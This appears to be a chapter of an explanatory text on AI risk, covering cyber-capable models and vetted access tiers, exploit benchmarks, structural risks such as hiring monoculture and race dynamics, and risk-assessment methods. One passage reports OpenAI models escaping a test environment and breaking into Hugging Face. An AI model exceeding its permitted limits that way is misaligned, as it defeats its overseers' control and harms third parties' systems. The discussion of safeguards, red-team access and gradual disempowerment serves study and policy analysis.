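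| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

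Applicants prove their identity. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must also confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. These checks provide facts about authorisation that may be missing from a request. No level permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block some permitted work.

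OpenAI also gives vetted users more access than the public. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. On 5 November the company announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research and available to a limited number of vetted customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on OpenAI's own test of building exploits, against 32.1% for its predecessor, and that independent verification is limited so far.

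A model with these skills must also stay within the limits its user sets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in the summer and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI code. OpenAI then included a simulation of that incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training. The company says that, without special safety instructions, the new model exceeded its limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. Training can reduce this risk because the user can tell the model which systems it may access, but training does not let the model know whether the user is lying about having permission.

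### What the government tests found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

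The simulated network had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it access to their networks.

By the summer, other models could do the same. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested several models, and CAISI (2026) published the results in July. The most capable US models reached 28.5 steps on average, and the two most reliable finished the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The testers had switched off these models' safeguards, so the figures measure what the models can do, not what someone could get from the public versions.

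### The argument that safety is not a model property

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use phishing to make a general argument about misuse. A phishing email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text may read exactly like a manager's reminder about a deadline. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model writing the email never receives. To make sure a model never wrote a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

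They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly lie outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also expect companies to identify malicious users more easily from an account's whole history than from one request.

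Events in 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument on intent. Both Anthropic and OpenAI ended up checking who their users were, since filters alone could not separate defenders from attackers. The argument is weaker on capability, because whether a model can build an exploit is a property of the model and affects how much harm a malicious user can do. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection beyond that of existing tools. But the models they were judging were much weaker and, according to AISI, could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

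Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that developers must work out which is best in each case. Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for this when they discuss nude images. A model cannot tell whether the person in the picture consented, but many developers refuse all such requests and consider the loss worthwhile. The strength of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on how much legitimate use a blanket refusal would prevent. Refusing to write any email would make a model useless to most people, whereas refusing to attack power-grid controls would affect very few legitimate users, and a company can vet those few.

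### Filtered data, refusals and biology

A developer could try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous ability by filtering its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch without texts related to biological threats. The models lacked this knowledge, kept their unrelated abilities, and resisted later attempts to teach it to them far better than models with ordinary safety training. However, the models were small, and the method suits narrow factual knowledge. Hacking skill is harder to filter out because it grows from general programming ability. Even with every article about hacking removed, the data would still contain millions of ordinary bug fixes that show what flaws look like.

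In biology, an attacker also faces practical obstacles after getting an answer from a model. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information on pathogens is already online and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, working safely in a laboratory and spreading the result. Evidence on whether models help novices with laboratory work is still limited. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial from that summer in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, which is not a significant difference. The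 AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. So few people finished the main sequence that the trial could have missed a real effect, and newer models may help more.

Refusals can reduce misuse even if determined attackers get past them. Suppose an attack is worth $100 to a bored teenager and $10,000 to a criminal gang. If refusals and account bans raise its cost from $20 to $500, the teenager gives up but the gang goes ahead. The $20 starting cost is realistic. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in a test by Anthropic, a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai combined two known flaws into a working exploit for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention.

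### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Defenders have some advantages. They can study their own code before they release it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* quotes Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

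The models' reports also seem fairly reliable. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, European agencies reviewed 27 software projects with several AI models, and maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed.

Repairs are much slower. By 22 May, according to its update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic had probably missed some patches. But some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time. After a patch appears, users still have to install it. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations wrote that companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

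Developers can help by sending a proposed patch with each report. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI prepared patches for 948 possible flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The project cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. Defenders are likely to gain most with software that has paid maintainers and updates itself, such as browsers. A better bug-finder does little to protect a hospital scanner that nobody has updated for years, but it can still help attackers find flaws in the scanner.

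### How long restricted access can work

Access controls lose much of their value once someone releases a comparable model without them. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, modify them and run the model privately, and its developer can no longer monitor how those copies are used, ban users or withdraw the model.

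AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks and from about seven months earlier on simulated network attacks. AISI considers the network attack result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

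The next two open models made further progress on ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser to measure how close a model gets to full control of a target.

| Open-weight model | Release in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24% | AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4% | Z.ai |

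eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Mythos 5 a score of 78.0% on the same benchmark. On a separate test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. By these figures, open models have caught up at finding flaws but not at exploiting them.

How much this matters is disputed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading closed models averaged 20. But GLM-5.3 was much stronger than Kimi K3. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, close to Mythos Preview's 56. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded on 29 September that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived without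 meaningful safeguards, less than six months after Anthropic restricted its own model. They wrote for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also cite a US government assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai delayed the public release for about two weeks to complete security checks and planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. But no company can enforce such a limit on private copies of a model.

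Restricted access therefore gives defenders a head start, which OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls a "defender's window". Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software and maintainers patch 100 a month. If an open model can find the same flaws five months later, 500 will still be unpatched. A seven-month gap would leave 300, and if maintainers worked twice as fast, none would remain after five months. A developer can pay for more patching even though it cannot control when a competitor releases its weights.

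A company can restrict each new model, so access to its best model may always require a check, even though each head start is temporary. The restrictions also continue to burden defenders. The Vanguard USA reports complaints from security researchers that limits on one of OpenAI's programmes for defenders put them behind attackers who use open models without guardrails. Refusing a defender prevents very little harm once attackers can get the same help elsewhere, so developers should relax their filters for tasks that open models can do just as well.

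## When the harm comes from many actors together

Anthropic could choose who used its most capable hacking model, but it could not stop a competitor from releasing a similar one a few months later. Even if each company, employer or government makes a reasonable decision about its own system, those decisions can do harm together.

### Structural risk

People who discuss AI risk usually ask whether someone misused a system or whether it malfunctioned. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both questions concern only the last step before a harm. They proposed also examining incentives and how actors affect one another, which they called a structural perspective. A risk is structural if it would stay about the same after any one person or organisation changed their behaviour.

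Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, when none was sure of the others' intentions. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still disagree about how much the railways contributed to the war.

Incentives can also affect how engineers build a system. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors while a new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that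 better engineering might have helped, but point out that the pressure to take risks would have remained.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), mostly leaves such risks aside. It divides the risks from very capable AI into misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acting against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. It puts structural risks out of scope because each one often needs its own remedy, and the remedies often require new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. Neither reason depends on how large the risks are.

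The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "systemic risks" for harms that result from widespread use of AI, and covers two of them, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. It has no chapter on structural risk, and it discusses competition between developers and dependence on a few models as obstacles to managing risk. A gradual loss of human control through over-reliance on AI appears mainly in a footnote.

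### One screen for many employers

Suppose five employers each screen job applicants with a different tool, and every tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five employers reject her in 0.032% of cases (0.2⁵). If they all buy the same tool and it gives each employer the same answer, all five reject her in 20% of cases.

| Per 10,000 qualified applicants who apply to all five | Five independent screens | One shared screen |
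|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Applicants whom every employer rejects | about 3 | 2,000 |
| Applicants whom no employer rejects | about 3,280 | 8,000 |

If five employers screen applicants with a 20% error rate, each employer's audit will find that rate whether they share one tool or use five independent ones. Sharing a tool does not increase the expected number of errors, but it concentrates them on the same people. Five independent tools would all misjudge the same applicant only 0.032% of the time, so the vendor of a shared tool would have to cut its error rate from 20% to 0.032% to protect applicants equally well.

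Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, and there is now field evidence of it from hiring. The company pymetrics had job applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. It trained models for its clients by comparing the results of at least 50 current employees in a job against random profiles. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. On average the models rejected 42% of applications, and employers rarely reconsidered them.

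If every decision had been independent at that average rate, about 3% of people with four applications would have failed all four, and about 0.02% of people with ten would have failed all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. People who apply ten times may choose more selective jobs, but Bommasani and colleagues adjusted for each position's rejection rate and still found that significantly more people were rejected every time than chance would produce.

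Few applicants were assessed by exactly the same model at two employers. Most of the correlation probably came from the games, because pymetrics reused each person's results for 330 days. Using separate models for separate clients therefore didn't make the decisions independent. In a simulation that ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, every applicant passed at least 52. But an applicant who applied somewhat more widely than people really do would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

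These results don't establish that the rejections were wrong. Employers who judged perfectly and independently would also turn down the same unsuitable people. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, total rejections were as common as chance would predict. But Kline's team had made the applications about equally attractive, which left the companies few real differences to agree on. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the correlation comes from sharing a vendor.

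### Why buying a different model may not help

An employer could try to avoid the problem by choosing a different language model from its competitors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much this would help in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models in one set of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern holds for newer models, their remaining errors will become more alike as their accuracy improves.

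Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers who each chose a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had picked applicants independently at random. But exclusion alone is a poor measure of harm here, because 20 employers who all ranked applicants perfectly for the same job would pick the same quarter and leave out 75%. Theoretical work that Kim and colleagues cite suggests that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who receive several offers can choose where to work.

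The stronger concern is that many employers could share the same prejudice. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites evidence that discrimination against Black applicants in the United States varies widely between employers. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced employer can still try another, but that helps much less if both use models with the same bias.

Sharing a model also creates single points of failure. Bengio and colleagues note that a few models support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all of these sectors at once. AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, could add to the danger. For example, many banking agents built on one model might withdraw money at once and cause a bank run. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes such structural risks as mostly theoretical. Correlated hiring decisions, by contrast, have already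 been observed.

### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

Monoculture can be unfair to individuals, and it can also make decisions worse overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that overall decisions can get worse even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In an invented example, two employers hire one candidate each, in random order, from a pool of one excellent candidate and two ordinary ones. A human recruiter ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%, but it gives both employers the same ranking.

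If both employers use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever it ranks her in the top two, which is 85% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first employer hires her 60% of the time and an ordinary candidate the other 40%. When the first employer hires an ordinary candidate, the second hires her if its recruiter ranked her first (60%) or second behind the person already hired (10%). That adds 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, so one of the two employers hires her 88% of the time. The total is higher than with the algorithm because the second recruiter ranks the candidates independently and can correct the first one's mistake.

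Each employer nevertheless does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does. The table gives one employer's chance of hiring her.

| Its own choice | If the other uses a recruiter | If the other uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Both therefore switch to the algorithm and end up with 42.5% each instead of 44%. Neither can repair this by switching back alone.

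The loss is often small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower than with human recruiters, and in another, with three employers, it is about 0.2% lower. Under some ranking models the effect disappears. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that when every employer picks the advice that suits it best, the total value is at least half the best achievable. Their proof assumes that no hire costs more than he or she contributes and that each source of advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly.

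Better engineering can also remove this loss. If the algorithm in the example ranked the excellent candidate first 80% of the time and second 10%, sharing it would succeed 90% of the time, compared with 88% for the two recruiters. Nobody has yet measured such a loss in a real labour market.

### The race model

Competition can also push AI developers to take risks that none of them would take alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models this mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

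A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also what the second team can expect to gain. If it accepts defeat, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays whenever s is greater than Δ / e, so the safest level at which the leader can still win is

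s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 20%.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ / (n × e), again up to 1. More teams and greater enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. Knowing the capabilities can also make it more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows the capabilities and averages 67% when everybody does. This is because the leader must guard against a rival that knows exactly how little safety it needs to give up to win.

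In the model, one winner takes everything and safety always slows development. Real developers sell competing products side by side, and customers may avoid an unreliable one. The formulas are therefore a poor guide to the actual chance of disaster, but they help identify what a remedy would have to change, such as the number of close competitors or how much each minds losing.

### The argument over pacing in 2026

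Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race model, too, only a team with a large lead can take full safety precautions and still win. The change is good evidence that competition limits what a developer will promise on its own, though it does not prove that competition made Anthropic's models less safe.

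In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

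Others rejected a general slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Opponents can also argue that a slowdown delays useful products and helps any country that refuses to join. Bengio and colleagues list other drawbacks of international coordination, including long negotiations and less freedom for countries to try different rules.

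Zuckerberg's argument has some support. OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September without any agreement among competitors, and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes how the company also gave up a planned release. But OpenAI had just seen its agents break out of their limits. A company that stops after such an incident might not stop for a danger it only suspects while a competitor is close behind.

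According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, an agreement on pace would need a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, technical means of monitoring them and a credible way to punish violations. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Embedded evaluators could help with monitoring. But if the race model is right, they should be careful about publishing how close the companies are to one another, because that knowledge can intensify the race.

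### Accurate detection and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Countries protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons, for example on submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe analysts' concern that AI could find these weapons by combining data from many sensors.

Suppose a country has ten missile submarines, and a rival launching a surprise attack has probability p of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that none survives is p¹⁰.

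| Chance of losing each submarine | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The rival can be almost certain that an attack would bring retaliation in the first two rows, but would probably escape it in the last. During a crisis, the submarines' owner would then have a reason to fire before it lost them, and the rival would have a reason to attack before the owner fired. War could start this way even if both governments wanted only to defend themselves, the detection software worked perfectly, and no autonomous weapon was involved. Making the software more accurate increases the danger, as it does with software for arresting peaceful protesters.

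Fear could be enough even if the detector worked poorly, because neither side would know exactly what the other could see. But the submarines' owner could respond with quieter submarines or decoys, and better sensors might also reassure a government that its rival was not preparing to attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that whether the scenario was plausible remained to be seen, and no government has publicly demonstrated that it can track all of a rival's submarines. The mechanism is theoretical, but governments have taken a similar one seriously. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, partly because strong defences could also have made retaliation fail.

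### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work at lower cost, organisations that keep using people will be at a disadvantage to those that don't. Each replacement makes sense to the manager or minister who decides on it, but together they remove one of the main reasons institutions have to look after people.

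Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers. A general strike would threaten its survival, so it has to listen to them. If AI companies later provide 90% of the revenue, the same strike would reduce that revenue only slightly. People may still be able to vote, but companies run largely by AI can pay for lobbying and for the media that voters see. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or seeking power.

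Critics answer that people would have AI systems too. If those systems served their owners faithfully, they could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. People could also live on income from shares or public funds instead of wages. Supporters reply that ownership depends on a government to enforce it, and that a government which no longer needs its citizens has less reason to do so. The two sides disagree about whether legal rights can last long without economic bargaining power. The evidence from countries that rely on oil revenue is partial and mixed, since some are dictatorships but Norway is a stable democracy.

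Another objection is that institutions may have time to adapt and may continue to need people. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will change the economy over decades and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI systems. Their prediction is also uncertain, because competition could reward companies that remove the human controllers.

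Some early steps in the argument can be measured. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents and found that tools for taking action, such as editing files or sending emails, grew from 27% of use, measured by downloads, in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. About 90% of downloads were for software work. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment so far, although demand for early-career workers had fallen in some exposed occupations, such as writing. They consider it highly speculative that the erosion of individual autonomy causes wider harm to society, and note that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such harm.

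## How such risks are found before deployment

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check only after a live pilot, but some of the problems were visible much earlier, because the subjective labels existed before anyone trained a model on them. Assessors can study a system's purpose and setting while it is still an idea and easy to drop. They are less likely to find structural risks this way, because studying one company's product reveals little about what its competitors will do.

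Some procedures for such early studies can lead to a decision not to build the system, while others only set how carefully a team should proceed.

### Three rules for technical fixes

The quickest test needs only a description of the problem and the proposed fix. The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson set it out in *Three rules for technological fixes* (2008). They wanted to explain why vaccination has been so much more successful than attempts to improve how schools teach reading.

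"Three rules for technological fixes" sets out when a technology is likely to solve a social problem. The first rule is that the technology itself must cause most of the improvement. A vaccine protects most people who receive it, even at a badly run clinic, whereas the success of a reading method depends heavily on the teacher, the child and the school. The second rule is that people must be able to judge the results by criteria that few dispute. The third is that research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already works. Vaccine researchers had such a core, which reading teachers lack.

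A patch for the unchecked name length in the hospital booking program meets all three rules. It closes the flaw wherever someone installs it, a tester can confirm that the old exploit fails, and programmers have standard ways to write it. A welfare fraud score does badly on all three. Investigators still have to find the error, people disagree about what counts as a fair result, and nobody has a reliable prediction method to improve on.

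An idea that breaks the rules is unlikely to solve its problem through technology alone, but it may still be harmless or useful. The rules come from a few historical comparisons, so they are better suited to initial screening than to a final decision.

### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out a much fuller procedure. The name stands for a risk and impact assessment from the point of view of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The procedure grew out of the 2021 proposal by Leslie and colleagues, who divided risk factors into modifiable and circumstantial ones. The 2026 edition groups them by where they arise. It has no legal force, so governments and companies may use all, part or none of it.

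A team first describes the system's purpose, its users and the people it may affect. It then works through lists of risk factors.

| Context | Examples of what the team examines |
|---|---|
| Application | The sector, existing law, the number of people affected, past discrimination, effects on children |
| Design and development | Alternatives to using AI, how well tested the technique is, data quality, the chance that someone repurposes the system |
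| Deployment | Staff training, whether human reviewers have real control, how directly the output determines a decision |

For each possible harm, the team estimates its probability and the three variables that make up its severity. Scale is how serious the harm would be. Scope covers how many people it would affect, how vulnerable they are and how long it would last. Reversibility is how far someone could restore the victims to their earlier position.

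Combining the variables is harder than estimating them. Suppose a school system would slightly discourage 2,000 pupils for a term and put 10 others on a vocational track they can't leave. If the team gives the first harm 1 point per pupil and the second 50, the totals are 2,000 and 500. The first harm looks four times as bad, although only the second is permanent. The Council of Europe prescribes no formula but suggests that teams consider both grave harms to a few people and slight harms to many.

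When assessing scope, teams also consider whether a system would add to the effects of similar systems elsewhere. An employer could find that its competitors already screen applicants with the same tool, but it would need to know what they had bought, and vendors may not disclose this.

Next comes triage, in which the team decides how much further work the system needs. It considers a set of "zero questions":

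- Would existing methods solve the problem better, and how much risk would AI add?
- Would the system meet the user's needs?
- Would its effects be fair across groups?
- Are the available data good enough?
- Does the organisation have the staff and money to manage the risks?
- How might someone misuse the system or use it beyond its purpose?

A team can stop studying the system here if it is nearly harmless. It can also decide not to build the system because the risks outweigh the benefits or the use is incompatible with human rights. Otherwise, it may consult the people affected, study the harms in more detail and write a plan to reduce them, after which it can return to the zero questions.

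HUDERIA can therefore lead a team to refuse to build a system, and its first zero question is close to the test for whether users need the purpose as stated. But it sets no threshold at which a team must refuse. The team that wants to build the system may also answer the questions, and consultation is optional.

### AI Mismatches

*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a narrower method for teams that have only an idea. The team compares the performance a task needs with what a model can realistically reach. A voicemail transcript can have quite a few mistakes and still be useful, because the recipient can usually guess what the caller meant, but a court transcript needs nearly every word to be right.

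The researchers collected 774 cases: 261 that involved harm, 64 widely used applications, and 449 industry case studies. They labelled the likely causes of each failure, then reduced the labels to seven comparisons over a year of weekly discussions. Each comparison is a three-by-three grid with the riskiest combinations in red.

Three of the grids matter most. The first compares required performance with expected performance. The second compares the expected performance gap between groups with the importance of avoiding it, and the third compares how often errors will occur with how much damage they do. The other four help a team make these estimates by examining, for example, what information the data lack and how easily users can spot a mistake.

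Two systems from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show how the method works. Both use public records to predict whether a child will enter foster care.

| | Family Screening Tool | Hello Baby |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a high score | An investigation, unless a supervisor overrides it | An offer of voluntary support to parents of a newborn |
| Cost of a false alarm | The county may wrongly separate a family | A family gets information it does not need |
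| Cost of a missed case | A child may stay in danger | The family can still use services open to everyone |
| Performance needed | Excellent | Moderate |

The records contain gaps, errors and past caseworkers' biases, so Saxena and colleagues expected only moderate performance from either model, which is enough for Hello Baby but too little for the screening tool. The county could reach this conclusion without training a model, and it could reduce the risk by changing how it uses the score.

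Moving a system to a new setting can create the same kind of mismatch. Thomson Reuters sold fraud detection to banks and shops, where a professional can release a payment the software wrongly froze. It later sold a similar product to benefit agencies, which had much worse data and clients who could not easily wait. According to Saxena and colleagues, this product left about 600,000 people in California without benefits they were entitled to.

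A result in the red area means the idea is probably infeasible. The researchers encourage teams to move such ideas to a safer area, which usually means building something else rather than giving up. They leave the final choice to the team and offer only careful mitigation if the team thinks risky work is unavoidable.

The method misses a large group of risks because it concerns harm from poor performance. Software that accurately picks out peaceful protesters for arrest, for example, has no mismatch. Saxena and colleagues also left out deliberate misuse, and they already knew which systems had failed when they applied the grids to their case studies. A fairer test would be to have teams rate new ideas and then follow what happened to them.

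Coarse grids can also mislead. Suppose a probability of at least 50% counts as "frequent" and a loss of 20 to 99 units counts as "moderate". A harm with a probability of 51% and a loss of 20 units then lands in a worse cell than one with a probability of 49% and a loss of 99 units, even though the expected loss is about 10 units for the first and 49 for the second. Teams should therefore treat a cell as a reason to discuss an idea further, especially when an estimate lies near a boundary.

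### Hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis comes from a different tradition, that of engineers who work on aircraft and power plants. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, developed the method, and *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies it to AI. It is based on the premise that a system can cause an accident even when every part works reliably.

Leveson defines a hazard more narrowly than Guide 51 does, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In the warehouse, a heavy box is a hazard under Guide 51, while Leveson's hazard would be a tired worker lifting that box quickly and without help. Her definition focuses on states that designers and managers can prevent.

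Analysts begin with the losses people want to avoid and list the states that could cause them. They turn each state into a constraint, such as "no worker lifts more than 20 kilograms alone", and assign it to someone who can enforce it. Then they look for ways control could fail. The person or machine in control may take an unsafe action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

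Dobbe lists four conditions for control: a goal that includes the safety constraints, a way to affect the system, a way to observe it, and an adequate model of how it behaves. A controller who lacks any of these cannot enforce a constraint.

A 2016 crash in Florida illustrates the kind of conclusion the method can produce. A Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown, died. Investigators found that the system was not designed to identify such a truck and that it let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that the maker must either ensure that the car detects crossing trucks, which would take internal redesign, or limit the vision system to situations where its errors can't create a hazard.

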